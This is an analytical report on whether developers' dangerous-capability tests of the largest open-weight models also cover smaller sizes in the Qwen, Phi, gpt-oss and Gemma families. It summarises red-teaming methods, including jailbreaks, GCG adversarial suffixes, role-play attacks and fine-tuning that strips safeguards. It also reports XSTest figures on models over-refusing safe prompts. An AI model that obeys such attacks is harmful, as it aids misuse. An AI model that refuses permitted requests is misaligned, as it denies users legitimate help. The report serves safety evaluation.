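Few people can run models of this size themselves. Willison puts the Qwen3.5 download at 807GB, while gpt-oss-120b fits on a chip with 80GB of memory. The smaller models in a family are therefore the practical choice for most users, including most malicious ones. Parameter counts and instructions for running a model don't show what its developer tested, so they can't support any entry for either generation, not even "no disclosed test".

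### What Meta and OpenAI measured

Meta published a cyber result for Qwen2-72B in July 2024, the same month as Alibaba's report on the model. Qwen2-72B was one of the comparison models in Meta's autonomous-attack test, in which no model completed a high-risk step. The result is weak reassurance because Meta used only light elicitation, but it is a dangerous-capability result for a named Qwen size, and Alibaba's report contains none.

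Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran the company's internal biology tests on Qwen 3 Thinking, one of three Chinese open models they compared with the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b.

The two models were closest on the long-form questions about creating biological threats, where the difference was within the margin of error. Some of the comparison models refused these questions at first, so the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers. This makes the result more informative than a refusal rate.

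Qwen did worse on TroubleshootingBench, where it and the other open models trailed both versions of the 120b. On the other two tests, Wallace and colleagues single out Kimi K2 (tacit knowledge) and DeepSeek R1-0528 (finding errors in published procedures) for comparison with the fine-tuned 120b.

Qwen was clearly competitive on written knowledge, but not on all four tests. OpenAI's broader conclusion about open models rests on "one or more" of them coming close on each test, so it doesn't mean that Qwen matched the fine-tuned 120b on most of the tests.

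The results are best read as a minimum for what Qwen can do, because Wallace and colleagues tested it without the fine-tuning and browsing tools they gave the 120b.

It is also unclear which size they describe. Wallace and colleagues list "Qwen3 Thinking" among the comparison models without a parameter count. The name doesn't identify the size, because every model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* can switch between a thinking and a non-thinking mode. It may also refer to a later model than the ones in that report. Winkler dates the Qwen3 release to April 2025, but Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's outside tests of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released that August. The biology result therefore can't fill the CBRN entry for any of the eight Qwen3 sizes.

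### Untested, or tested and unpublished?

Alibaba may not have run any dangerous-capability tests on these models. The Qwen Team reports 15 benchmarks for even the 0.6B base model. If it had tested the models for weapons knowledge or hacking and found little, it could easily have added a line saying so to reports of this length.

Alibaba may instead have run tests without publishing the results. The team had a set of safety prompts in 2024, trained Qwen2.5 with a reward model that favoured harmless answers, and labelled Qwen3's training data for safety, so it probably kept measuring safety after Qwen2. Because this work concerns harmful content and refusals, it makes unpublished refusal tests likely but is much weaker evidence of unpublished tests for weapons, hacking or autonomy.

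Stanford CRFM's zeros don't show whether Alibaba did nothing or didn't disclose what it did. On several indicators, a developer can earn the point by disclosing that it does nothing. Alibaba would have earned points by stating that it sets no risk thresholds, or that it has no contracts with outside evaluators, but it stated neither.

Whether Alibaba tested for dangerous capabilities and didn't publish the results or didn't test at all, someone deciding whether to rely on a Qwen model has no evidence from the developer. Alibaba can still publish any results it has or run the missing tests, but tests run now would come after the models have spread. According to Alibaba figures quoted by Stanford CRFM, people had downloaded Qwen models more than 300 million times and built over 100,000 derivative models from them.

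If Alibaba has unpublished results, readers would also need to know which model sizes they cover. The larger Qwen3 models score close together in the team's own tests, all run with step-by-step reasoning.

| Benchmark | 235B-A22B | 32B | 30B-A3B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.1 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 70.7 | 65.7 | 62.6 | 63.5 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 70.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 70.4 |

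The 14B has about a seventeenth of the largest model's parameters, but it is only seven points behind in science and programming and level with it in tool use. This is partly because the team distilled every Qwen3 size except the 32B and the 235B-A22B from larger models.

A clearly reassuring result for the 235B-A22B would probably hold for the 14B too, since the 14B scores lower on all three benchmarks. A worrying result for the larger model would be almost as worrying for the 14B, which many more people can run because it needs far less memory.

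## What do the Phi reports disclose?

None of the Phi documents discussed below reports a CBRN, cyber or autonomy result, so every model in the table is marked "no disclosed test" in all three domains. Microsoft has published more safety figures for Phi than Alibaba has for Qwen, and for Phi-3 it gives them for each model size, but they measure how the models respond to harmful requests or how well they recognise harmful text.

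Phi also has no large model whose test results could apply to the small ones. Apart from one mixture-of-experts model, the Phi-3 and Phi-4 models have between 3.8 and 15 billion parameters. But Microsoft has made several variants from the same base model, and the base model's test results may not apply to them after further training.

| Model | Size | Safety tests disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, small and medium (2024) | 3.8B, 7B, 14B | Red-teaming, with harmful-content and refusal scores for each size |
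| Phi-3.5-mini (2024) | 3.8B | Harmful-content and refusal scores |
| Phi-3.5-MoE (2024) | 16×3.8B | The same scores, plus red-teaming in four languages |
| Phi-4 (2024) | 14B | Two-week red-teaming exercise and harmful-content scores |
| Phi-4-mini (2025) | 3.8B | Red-teaming in eight languages, no scores in the card |
| Phi-4-multimodal (2025) | 5.6B | Red-teaming of audio input, and image safety scores |
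| Phi-4-reasoning and reasoning-plus (2025) | 14B | Automated conversations without scores, and toxic-language detection scores |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (2025) | 3.8B | Automated tests, no scores in the card |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision (2026) | 15B | Automated tests, with failure rates for text and images |

### Phi-3: looking for harmful content

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker et al., 2024) describes how Microsoft trained and tested the models in repeated rounds. In each round, the model team trained a candidate model on safety data, ran automated tests and passed it to Microsoft's AI Red Team, an internal group independent of the people doing the safety training. The red team looked for ways to make the model produce harmful content, and the model team used its findings in the next round.

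The red team imitated two kinds of user. One asks for harmful content directly, and the other tries basic tricks, such as encoding the request or using a published jailbreak. Neither changes the model's weights, so the scenarios leave out the attacker who matters most for an open-weight model, someone who fine-tunes it. Yet Microsoft's *Phi-4-mini-instruct* card encourages developers to fine-tune the company's later models and provides example code.

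The red team's topics included "phishing and cybersecurity", alongside hate speech, sexual content and violence. This is the closest the Phi-3 tests came to testing a dangerous capability, but the red team scored whether a response was harmful, not whether it would work, so a clumsy phishing email could count as harmful just as a convincing one would. In Meta's phishing test of Llama 3, by contrast, a message had to persuade a simulated victim.

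The safety training reduced harmful responses to the red team's prompts by an average of 75%. That is a large improvement for ordinary users, but someone with the weights can undo the training, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b.

### Refusals don't follow size

According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the red team examined Phi-3-mini repeatedly during its safety training. Microsoft then put the small and medium models through the same process, using identical datasets and slightly more samples. It therefore didn't assume that safety results for one size would hold for the others.

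The table gives the main scores for each size, with Phi-4 for comparison. In the first three rows, another AI model talked with the Phi model and rated the harm in its answers. Each of these scores is the share of answers that reached a set severity. XSTest is a public set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts.

| Test | Phi-3-mini 3.8B | Phi-3-small 7B | Phi-3-medium 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
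| Jailbreaks (lower is better) | 0.123 | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.073 |
| Continuing harmful content (lower is better) | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| Summarising harmful content (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.102 |
| XSTest: unsafe prompts refused (higher is better) | 0.750 | 0.965 | 0.790 | Not given |
| XSTest: safe prompts refused (lower is better) | 0.232 | 0.264 | 0.124 | Not given |

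The middle size refused unsafe prompts far more often than the other sizes did, and it also refused safe prompts the most often. Phi-2, an older 2.7B model, refused only 1.5% of the unsafe prompts. Refusal rates evidently depend much more on training than on size, so testing every size was worthwhile.

Microsoft was less thorough with Phi-3.5. Haider and colleagues describe red-teaming Phi-3.5-MoE in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, with fluent speakers writing the prompts. Role-playing over several turns got the model to produce violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages. They describe no such exercise for Phi-3.5-mini, but they give automated scores for both models. Mini and MoE refused malicious prompts at similar rates in French (87.4% and 86.5%), but mini refused them less often in Japanese (60.0%, compared with 71.4% for MoE).

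### Phi-4: a stronger model, similar tests

Microsoft's AI Red Team tested Phi-4 in a two-week exercise. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model behaved much like the Phi-3 family, and that Microsoft addressed several risky behaviours with more safety training. It also calls for further red-teaming across a wider range of harms. The automated jailbreak test covered topics such as "step-by-step illegal advice" and violence against real people. Phi-4 did better than Phi-3-medium on that test, but was more likely to continue harmful content.

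One of the red team's attacks used a model's weights. The team ran an algorithm called GCG on Phi-3-medium to find adversarial suffixes, strings of text that make a model less likely to refuse. The suffixes didn't work on Phi-4, but anyone who downloads Phi-4 can run GCG on it directly.

Phi-4 was much better at science than the 14B Phi-3. Microsoft's download card, *phi-4*, lists scores of 56.1 for Phi-4 and 31.2 for the older model on the science test GPQA. Google tested Gemma 3 for CBRN knowledge after its score on similar questions rose by about a third as much. In Microsoft's comparison, Phi-4 also outscored Llama 3.3 70B (49.1) and GPT-4o (50.6). Meta had considered an earlier 70B Llama capable enough to include in its study of chemical and biological attack planning, so Phi-4's small size was not a good reason to skip a test of this kind.

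Microsoft may have done more than it disclosed. In the technical report, the Phi-4 team thanks a member of the company's Deployment Safety Board for help evaluating the model's safety and security, but the report doesn't describe what the board reviewed.

The red team chose different topics for the two smaller Phi-4 models. For Phi-4-mini, it covered hate speech and bias, violent crimes, specialised advice and election information. Microsoft reports that the model resisted jailbreaks in all eight languages, but that prompts drawing on local culture could still produce harmful content.

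The red team concentrated on audio when testing Phi-4-multimodal, which builds on Phi-4-mini and also accepts images and speech. Microsoft's *Phi-4-multimodal-instruct* lists harmful content, self-injury and "exploits" among the areas tested. The card doesn't define "exploits", which could mean hacking or ways of manipulating the model, and gives no score for that area. The published figures are for image safety. In the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), the model scores 7.96 and 6.39 on two benchmarks, and OpenAI's GPT-4V scores 8.55 and 6.81.

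### Do the reasoning variants get their own tests?

Phi-4-reasoning is Phi-4 with further training to solve problems step by step, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus adds a round of reinforcement learning on mathematics. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes new safety tests, so Microsoft didn't rely only on the results for Phi-4.

In the main test, one language model posed as a user and another judged the replies for successful jailbreaks, harmful content and leaked intellectual property. Abdin and colleagues report a "minor regression" compared with Phi-4 but give no figures. They name only Phi-4-reasoning, so it is unclear whether the result also covers the plus version. They warn that current judge models handle long reasoning poorly and may raise false alarms or miss problems.

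The Phi reports give figures for both versions on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can tell toxic statements from neutral ones. Phi-4-reasoning recognised 86.7% of the toxic statements, up from 72.6% for Phi-4. This skill is useful for moderating content but has no bearing on weapons or hacking.

Microsoft published no dangerous-capability results for Phi-4, so there are no published results to apply to its reasoning variants. Even if there were, Microsoft would still need to show that the extra training had added no relevant ability. OpenAI tried to show this for gpt-oss-safeguard, and Meta for its Llama 3.2 vision models.

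OpenAI based its argument on the new training data, so the argument would not apply to Phi-4-reasoning, whose further training included science and code. Phi-4-reasoning scores 67.1 on GPQA Diamond and Phi-4-reasoning-plus scores 69.3, both well above Phi-4's 56.1. Both also improved by 30% to 60% on planning and algorithmic problems that the training had not targeted. More reassuringly, Abdin and colleagues found smaller gains in biology and chemistry than in physics and mathematics.

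Phi-4-mini-reasoning is a clearer example of a model improving in subjects outside its training data. Microsoft's *Phi-4-mini-reasoning* reports that the company trained this 3.8B model only on synthetic mathematics, using solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The model's score on GPQA Diamond still rose from 36.9 to 52.0. GPQA's questions are about biology, physics and chemistry, although the card describes GPQA Diamond as a set of mathematical questions. A developer therefore can't assume that a variant trained only on mathematics has gained nothing in science.

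Microsoft says the model is "designed and tested for math reasoning only", which is guidance for developers and doesn't restrict what anyone else does with it. For safety testing, the company used an automated tool to check for harmful content, jailbreaks and answers that stray from the supplied material, but it gives no scores. The card refers readers to itself for more information. NVIDIA's *phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning* gives a similar restriction to mathematics for a later 3.8B model.

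### Phi-4-reasoning-vision: trained to use a computer

Microsoft added image understanding to Phi-4-reasoning in March 2026. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) says that the safety evaluation "built upon the established practices" used for Phi-4-reasoning. Microsoft reused the method but ran new tests instead of extending the earlier results. Automated red-teaming covered sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content, copyright and jailbreaks. The model failed 1.4% of the text tests and 4.5% of the image tests, which suggests that images provided a new way to get around its refusals.

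Aneja and colleagues also trained the model to operate computers. It can find buttons, menus and text fields on a screen, and they call it a strong foundation for agents that navigate desktops, websites and phones. It scores 88.2 on ScreenSpot-v2, which tests whether a model can locate the right item in a screenshot. An agent needs this skill to use ordinary software, but the test doesn't measure whether the model could complete a long task alone. The report contains no autonomy evaluation, though one would have been more relevant to this model than to any earlier Phi.

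### Does the training data keep dangerous knowledge out?

Microsoft trains Phi largely on synthetic data (text written by AI models) and on web pages filtered for quality. A small model trained on such textbook-style material may never learn the obscure facts needed to build a weapon. Parts of Microsoft's documentation would support this safety argument, but the company doesn't make it.

In the cards for both 3.8B Phi-4 models, Microsoft acknowledges that the models lack the "capacity to store too much factual knowledge" and presents this as a weakness that leads to factual errors. To leave more room for reasoning, it also removed some facts from the training data, and it gives the result of a particular Premier League match as an example. In a data summary for Phi-4-multimodal, Microsoft (2025) again says it selected data to improve reasoning and doesn't mention hazardous knowledge.

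The *Phi-4 Technical Report* provides the best evidence that synthetic data limits knowledge. Microsoft trained a 13B model entirely on synthetic data and compared it with Phi-3-medium. The 13B model scored 12.1 points higher on the programming test HumanEval but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

However, Microsoft tried to fix this loss by making only 40% of Phi-4's training mixture synthetic and adding knowledge-heavy web pages and sources such as academic data and books. The experimental model's score therefore doesn't measure the released Phi-4's knowledge.

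Phi-4 scores 3.0 on SimpleQA, another test of factual recall, down from 7.6 for the 14B Phi-3. Microsoft had trained Phi-4 to decline questions it was likely to get wrong, and the version without this training scored higher, so the low score partly reflects questions the model declined.

A model that recalls trivia poorly can still be strong in science. Phi-4's score fell on SimpleQA but rose 25 points on GPQA. Users can also make up for missing facts by connecting the model to a search engine, as Microsoft suggests, so a model's ability to use facts may matter more than its ability to store them. Microsoft could test the argument directly by measuring Phi-4's hazardous knowledge with and without search.

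### "Marginal risk" again

Microsoft gave one reason for release that could cover severe harms. Haider and colleagues write that releasing Phi-3 "does not have a meaningful impact on marginal risk", because larger, more advanced models and other information were already available. Google made nearly the same argument for Gemma, and neither company names a model for comparison or cites a dangerous-capability result.

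Microsoft also writes that the benefits of release will outweigh the risks. It bases this on its safety training and its evaluations, which covered harmful content and refusals. In the same paper, Microsoft acknowledges that people might use the models for "fraud, spam, or malware production" and asks developers to make sure their applications obey the law. That request won't stop someone who intends to write malware, and Microsoft doesn't report how well the models can write it.

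The argument was easier to make for Phi-3 than for Phi-4, which beat several much larger models in science. Neither the safety section of the *Phi-4 Technical Report* nor the Phi-4 card repeats the argument.

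## Does a test of the largest model settle the question for the smaller ones?

Meta, Google and OpenAI all relied on tests of large models when they released smaller ones with no disclosed test of their own. The developers' benchmark tables mostly support this practice within one generation, because the larger model nearly always scores higher, especially on recalled facts. The support is weaker for hacking, where scores differ less between sizes. The tables don't support relying on tests of an older generation, because a new small model can outscore an old large one.

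Google and Microsoft also argued that stronger open models already exist. This argument requires that someone has tested the stronger models, though not the smaller one, and it does not cover people who can only run small models.

### The argument and its premises

Let L be the largest model in a family and S a smaller one. A tester measures L's ability in one domain, such as biology, and gets a score, c(L). No test draws out everything, so let e be the further ability that better prompts, tools or training would have revealed. The tester clears L if its full ability is below T, the threshold at which the developer would want extra safeguards:

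c(L) + e < T

Now let c\*(S) be what S can do when fully elicited. The test of L clears S only if S does no better than L:

c\*(S) ≤ c(L) + e < T

S could be slightly more capable than L and still be below the threshold, as long as the difference is smaller than the margin, T − (c(L) + e). The wider the margin, the less it matters exactly how the two sizes compare.

Suppose the threshold is 60 points and the invented model Heron-30B scores 40. Its developer estimates that better elicitation would add 10 points, bringing it to 50, which is still 10 below the threshold. Heron-3B scores 35. If elicitation adds 10 points to the smaller model too, it reaches 45, which is below the larger model's 50, so testing the larger model was enough. If elicitation adds 20, the smaller model reaches 55, which is above the larger model's 50 but still below the threshold. If it adds 30, the smaller model reaches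 65 and crosses the threshold, although the larger model does not.

The comparison between S and L rests on three premises:

- Larger models are more able in the domain tested.
- Elicitation adds no more to S than to L.
- S has no input or skill that L lacks.

The argument can only show that a smaller model is below the threshold. If L crosses the threshold, S may or may not, and the developer has to test S to find out.

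Outsiders can't do this sum for a whole domain in any of the five families. OpenAI comes closest to publishing T. It uses the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% as an indicative threshold on one biology test, TroubleshootingBench, but hasn't published how its tests combine into a High rating. The other developers give no threshold score. Some evidence about e exists for one model, gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues tried three further ways to raise its hacking scores, and none added more than four percentage points. On a multiple-choice biology test, taking the most common of several answers didn't raise its score.

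### gpt-oss: a wide gap in knowledge, a narrow one in software

OpenAI published scores for both gpt-oss models on 19 benchmarks, counting tests with and without tools separately, at three levels of reasoning effort. The 120b scored higher than the 20b in 55 of the 57 comparisons, though the gap varied a great deal. The 20b scored higher at high effort on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 98.7 to 97.9 when both models could use tools. It was also 0.6 points ahead at medium effort on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems.

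The table shows selected scores at high effort. SimpleQA and PersonQA come from a separate set of tests, for which the card doesn't give the effort level.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 120b | 20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts, without browsing | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| PersonQA | Recall of facts about people, without browsing | 29.8 | 15.5 |
| HealthBench Hard | Difficult conversations about health | 30.0 | 10.8 |
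| GPQA Diamond, no tools | Difficult science questions | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| Tau-Bench Retail | Calling software functions | 67.8 | 54.8 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code | 44.4 | 34.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 62.4 | 60.7 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | Competition mathematics | 97.9 | 98.7 |

The 120b recalls at least about twice as many facts as the 20b and scores almost three times as high on the hardest health conversations. If weapons knowledge follows the same pattern as other specialist knowledge, the 20b would score well below the 120b on the biology tests.

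Google's figures also suggest that recall depends on model size. The table below puts two generations of models from the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* in one list, from smallest to largest.

| Model | SimpleQA | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.2 | 19.2 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.0 | 30.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.3 | 28.8 | 49.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.3 | 40.9 | 83.8 |
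| Gemma 2 27B | 9.2 | 34.3 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.0 | 42.4 | 89.0 |

SimpleQA scores rise with every step up in size within each generation. MATH scores depend much more on the generation, and the 1B from 2025 comes close to the 9B from 2024. A small model can apparently learn to reason much better without remembering many more facts. The Gemma Team did find only marginal differences between the 4B, 12B and 27B in how often they reproduced passages of training data word for word, but that is a different skill from answering factual questions.

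### Hacking ability follows size only loosely

Software skills matter more for cyber attacks, and the gpt-oss results on these skills are mixed. The two models score almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, but the 120b scores 13 points higher at calling functions and 10 points higher at editing code. A long attack on a network requires a model to use tools reliably over many steps, so the 120b should have a clearer advantage in such an attack than in finding a flaw in a piece of code.

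Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports an outside test from April 2026 that compared the two sizes directly. Several models were given short pieces of code, mostly from flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate its Mythos model. The gpt-oss results were as follows.

| Task | Better gpt-oss model |
|---|---|
| Recognising harmless code that looks flawed | 20b |
| Spotting a known flaw | Level |
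| Assessing whether that flaw was exploitable | 120b |
| Recognising that the flaw had been repaired | 120b |
| Analysing a subtler flaw | 120b |

The 20b's one win is weak evidence that it is better at anything. It correctly called the harmless code safe, but it also reported a flaw in the repaired code in all three runs, so it does not generally avoid false alarms. Fort works for AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools and benefits if small models look capable. The models also received detailed context about where to look and hints about the type of flaw, according to *are mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

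Fort's ranking of models changed from task to task, so "cyber" is hard to treat as one ability that grows with size. In Meta's phishing test, Llama 3 70B also succeeded more often than the larger 405B, though the test used copies of the 70B as victim and judge.

For gpt-oss, the distance below OpenAI's High threshold makes up for some of this uncertainty. In August 2025 OpenAI judged its best released models to be well below High for hacking, so the 20b could have matched or slightly beaten the 120b without coming near the threshold. The margin was probably thinner in biology, where OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High, but the 20b trailed the 120b by much more in knowledge than in hacking. The 20b was therefore very probably below High in both categories when OpenAI released it. The same reasoning would not work for a family whose largest model came close to the hacking threshold,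 because the smaller models would not be far behind it.

### Does extra effort help the smaller model more?

The benchmark gap between two sizes depends on the reasoning effort at which they are tested. On SWE-bench Verified, the 120b leads the 20b by 10.5 points at low effort but only 1.7 at high effort. A developer who compared the sizes only at low effort would have overestimated the difference at high effort.

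Tools have a similar effect at high effort. OpenAI ran five tests with and without them, and the 20b gained more from tools on all five.

| Test, at high effort | 120b's lead without tools | 120b's lead with tools |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 233 | 106 |

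The mathematics results partly reflect a ceiling, since the 120b was already close to 100, but that doesn't explain the other three. The pattern is mixed at low and medium effort, and tools made the 20b worse on Codeforces at low effort, but a determined attacker would choose the setting that works best.

Poor recall is less reassuring about weapons when a model can look up facts it doesn't know. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers supplied a relevant text. Human experts search more effectively than beginners, so a more knowledgeable model might also get more out of a search engine. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

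Repeated attempts are another form of elicitation. Under Wallace and colleagues' formula, when the chance of success per attempt is small, a model with half that chance needs about 2^(1/α) times as many attempts to reach the same overall chance of success. That is twice as many if attempts are independent (α = 1), and four times as many if α is 0.5.

The 20b needs about 30% less computation per token than the 120b. If both models write answers of the same length, the 20b gives an attacker more successes for the same computation only if its chance of success per attempt is more than 70% of the 120b's, or 84% if α is 0.5. The 20b could therefore be more efficient on tasks where the two models perform almost equally well, but it would not be on tasks that depend on recall.

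Software built around a model can also make up for some of its weaknesses. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a scanning program that repeatedly found one of the flaws from Fort's test using models with as few as 3.6 billion active parameters, the same number as gpt-oss-20b. This shows that a small model's score on its own can understate what a user could do with it, though it doesn't show that the program helps small models more than large ones.

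Distillation may be the most serious difficulty. A student can become more capable than its size suggests, and its teacher may be more capable than the L that the developer tested. The Gemma Team distilled every size of Gemma 3 and refined them with a large teacher that it doesn't name. In one of its experiments, students trained for a short time did better with a small teacher, but students trained for longer did better with a large one.

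Anyone can train an open-weight model further after its release. When Microsoft trained the 3.8B Phi-4-mini on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, its gap with the 14B Phi-4 on GPQA Diamond fell from 19 points to 4. The 14B model also improved when Microsoft trained it further, so a fair comparison would give both sizes the same extra training.

Some evidence favours the developers. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. An attacker who only removes refusals would then gain more from L than from S. The five families provide no such comparison for fuller fine-tuning, because only OpenAI reports adversarial fine-tuning, and only for one size.

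### Gemma 4: which model counts as the largest?

A family that includes a mixture-of-experts model may have no single order of size. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has more than twice as many total parameters as the 12B but uses a third as many for each token. The table shows some of the scores in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, with the previous generation's largest model for comparison.

| Test or feature | E2B | E4B | 12B | 26B-A4B | 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
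|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 60.0 | 69.4 | 77.2 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 67.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 42.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 44.0 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 29.1 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | 3.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 36.0 | 4.0 |
| Tau2, telecom | 19.7 | 18.4 | 54.4 | 43.0 | 69.3 | 3.1 |
| Audio input | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The 26B-A4B scores higher than the 12B on 13 of the 16 tests that both took. The 12B scores higher on the other three, including Terminal Bench Hard and the telecom test, which both require the model to act over several steps. Terminal Bench Hard consists of difficult command-line tasks, and in the telecom test the model handles customer service problems with software tools. Terminal Bench Hard is the closest of Google's published tests to the skills involved in hacking or autonomous work.

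A hacking test of the 26B-A4B would therefore be poor grounds for clearing the 12B. A test of the 31B would be much better. The 31B scores twice as high as the 12B on Terminal Bench Hard, and a smaller Gemma 4 model beats it on only one of the 17 tests, by a single point. A developer that tests only one model should choose the one that scores highest on related tasks, which may not be the one with the most parameters.

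The three smallest models also accept audio, which the two largest do not, so a test of the 31B can't cover it. The gap is probably harmless for weapons and hacking, because someone could transcribe a recording with other software and give the text to the 31B. Image input could matter more, since OpenAI cites gpt-oss-120b's lack of it as a limit on the model's usefulness in the laboratory. Meta ran extra evaluations of its Llama 3.2 vision models because image input was new.

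Tse and colleagues recommend that developers re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, architecture, tool use or release method. Gemma 4 12B would qualify for re-testing because Google trained it from scratch with a new design that processes images and sound without separate encoders. Google released it two months after the rest of the family.

### Why a result doesn't carry over to the next generation

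Gemma 4 E2B scores 43.4 on GPQA Diamond and Gemma 3 27B scores 42.4. The newer model has about a tenth of the older one's parameters by Google's count, and it leads on 10 of the 15 tests run on both. It trails on four, including the two broad tests of academic knowledge, which fits the pattern that recall depends on model size. Part of the improvement comes from a new mode in which Gemma 4 models reason before they answer, but anyone who downloads the model can switch that mode on.

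If Google had cleared Gemma 3 27B for some ability that depends on reasoning, the result would not have covered even E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model. The last Gemma model with disclosed hacking results is the older Gemma 2 27B, and E2B beats it on both GPQA Diamond (43.4 to 34.3) and MMLU-Pro (60.0 to 56.9).

Size is a useful guide to a model's capability only when the developer holds most other things constant. Models in one generation usually share data, methods and a release date, so parameter count accounts for much of the difference between them. Models from different generations differ in all of these, so a lower parameter count doesn't show that a new model is less capable than an older one. A developer who wants to reuse the older model's test result has to show that some other way.

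### "Stronger open models already exist"

The other main justification, that the release adds little marginal risk, doesn't depend on any of the three premises about size. It could even justify releasing a model above the threshold if others had already released one.

There is a good case for this view because it keeps precautions in proportion to the harm they can prevent. Withholding a weak model achieves little when strong ones can already be downloaded. Tse and colleagues accept the principle and recommend lighter testing for releases well below the frontier. The argument also applies to the smaller sizes in a family. Once OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss-120b, anyone able to run it had little to gain from gpt-oss-20b.

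However, the value of a comparison depends on what people know about the other model. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against existing alternatives. DeepSeek-R1 is the only open model ranked above Gemma 3 27B on Google's leaderboard. Casper and colleagues' survey includes it among the model families whose developers reported no tests after tampering. Google's comparison therefore shows at most that Gemma 3 was no worse than a model whose developer had not disclosed its worst case.

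OpenAI's version is better because it tested rivals' models without the fine-tuning it gave gpt-oss. If a rival's model matches gpt-oss despite that disadvantage, it is at least as capable. OpenAI's evidence is still limited, because scores vary randomly by several points, so some models can't be ranked, and most of the tests use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones.

Small increases in capability can also add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40, the threshold is 60, and each new release beats the previous best by 3 points. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but the seventh release scores 61. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and concludes that companies or regulators must first set a level of risk they will tolerate, then measure each increase against it. Developers can therefore assess marginal risk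 in addition to using a threshold, but not instead of using one.

### Who can run the smaller model?

Both justifications compare what the models can do but not how many people can run them. gpt-oss-20b needs 16GB of memory, while gpt-oss-120b needs 80GB. The range is even wider for Gemma 4, where the 31B model takes up 19.2GB and the E2B takes up 0.8GB in compressed form, which stores each parameter in fewer bits.

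For someone with a 16GB computer, the relevant alternative to gpt-oss-20b is the best model that could already run on it, because a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-R1 is too large to be a practical substitute. None of the developers made this comparison for a smaller model.

A threshold based on ability alone leaves out how many people can run the model, which also affects the risk. If n people with bad intentions can run a model and each has a chance q of causing serious harm with its help, the expected number of successes is roughly n × q. If ten times as many such people can run S as can run L, S is the less dangerous release only if it gives each of them less than a tenth of the chance that L gives.

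More people can also modify a smaller model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers who can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams, and actors with nearly the resources of the model's developer. They think misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning those models takes so much computing power and expertise. Those requirements are a weaker protection against misuse when a model fits on a home computer.

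Access is a stronger reason to test small models for biology than for hacking, even though small models have less biological knowledge. OpenAI defines its High level in biology by the help a model gives to novices, who are the most likely to have only ordinary hardware. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced attackers who use AI to scale up their operations, and those attackers can afford to run the larger model.

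The access argument also has a weakness, because people don't need to own the hardware. They can rent a suitable chip by the hour or use a hosted copy of the larger model. But renting leaves records and a host can cut off a user, whereas nobody can monitor a model running on someone's own machine. The small model therefore still extends access, but by less than the memory figures suggest.

### Where limited testing effort should go

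Developers can reasonably reply that they can't test everything and should concentrate on the model most likely to be dangerous. Good tests take a lot of work and computation. Meta's hacking study took two hours of practical work from each of 62 employees, and OpenAI needed scientists to write its new biology test and others to set a human baseline. Casper and colleagues say that testing tampering attacks exhaustively would take too much computation, because even one kind of fine-tuning can vary in data, length and many technical settings. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model they used for comparison.

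The formal argument supports this reply. A developer that spreads its effort over five sizes will draw out less of each model's ability, so e will be larger and more uncertain for all of them. One thorough test of L, with serious fine-tuning, is better evidence of the family's worst case than five quick tests. Google gives a similar reason for its streamlined testing of Gemma 3.

But the reply justifies skipping only the labor-intensive work on smaller models. Once a developer has written an automated test and set the human baseline, running one more model through it takes little effort. OpenAI ran its internal biology tests on three other developers' models, but its card and paper give no score for gpt-oss-20b on any of those tests. For Gemma 2, Google reported hacking scores for CodeGemma 7B, a model from the previous generation, but not for the 9B model it was releasing.

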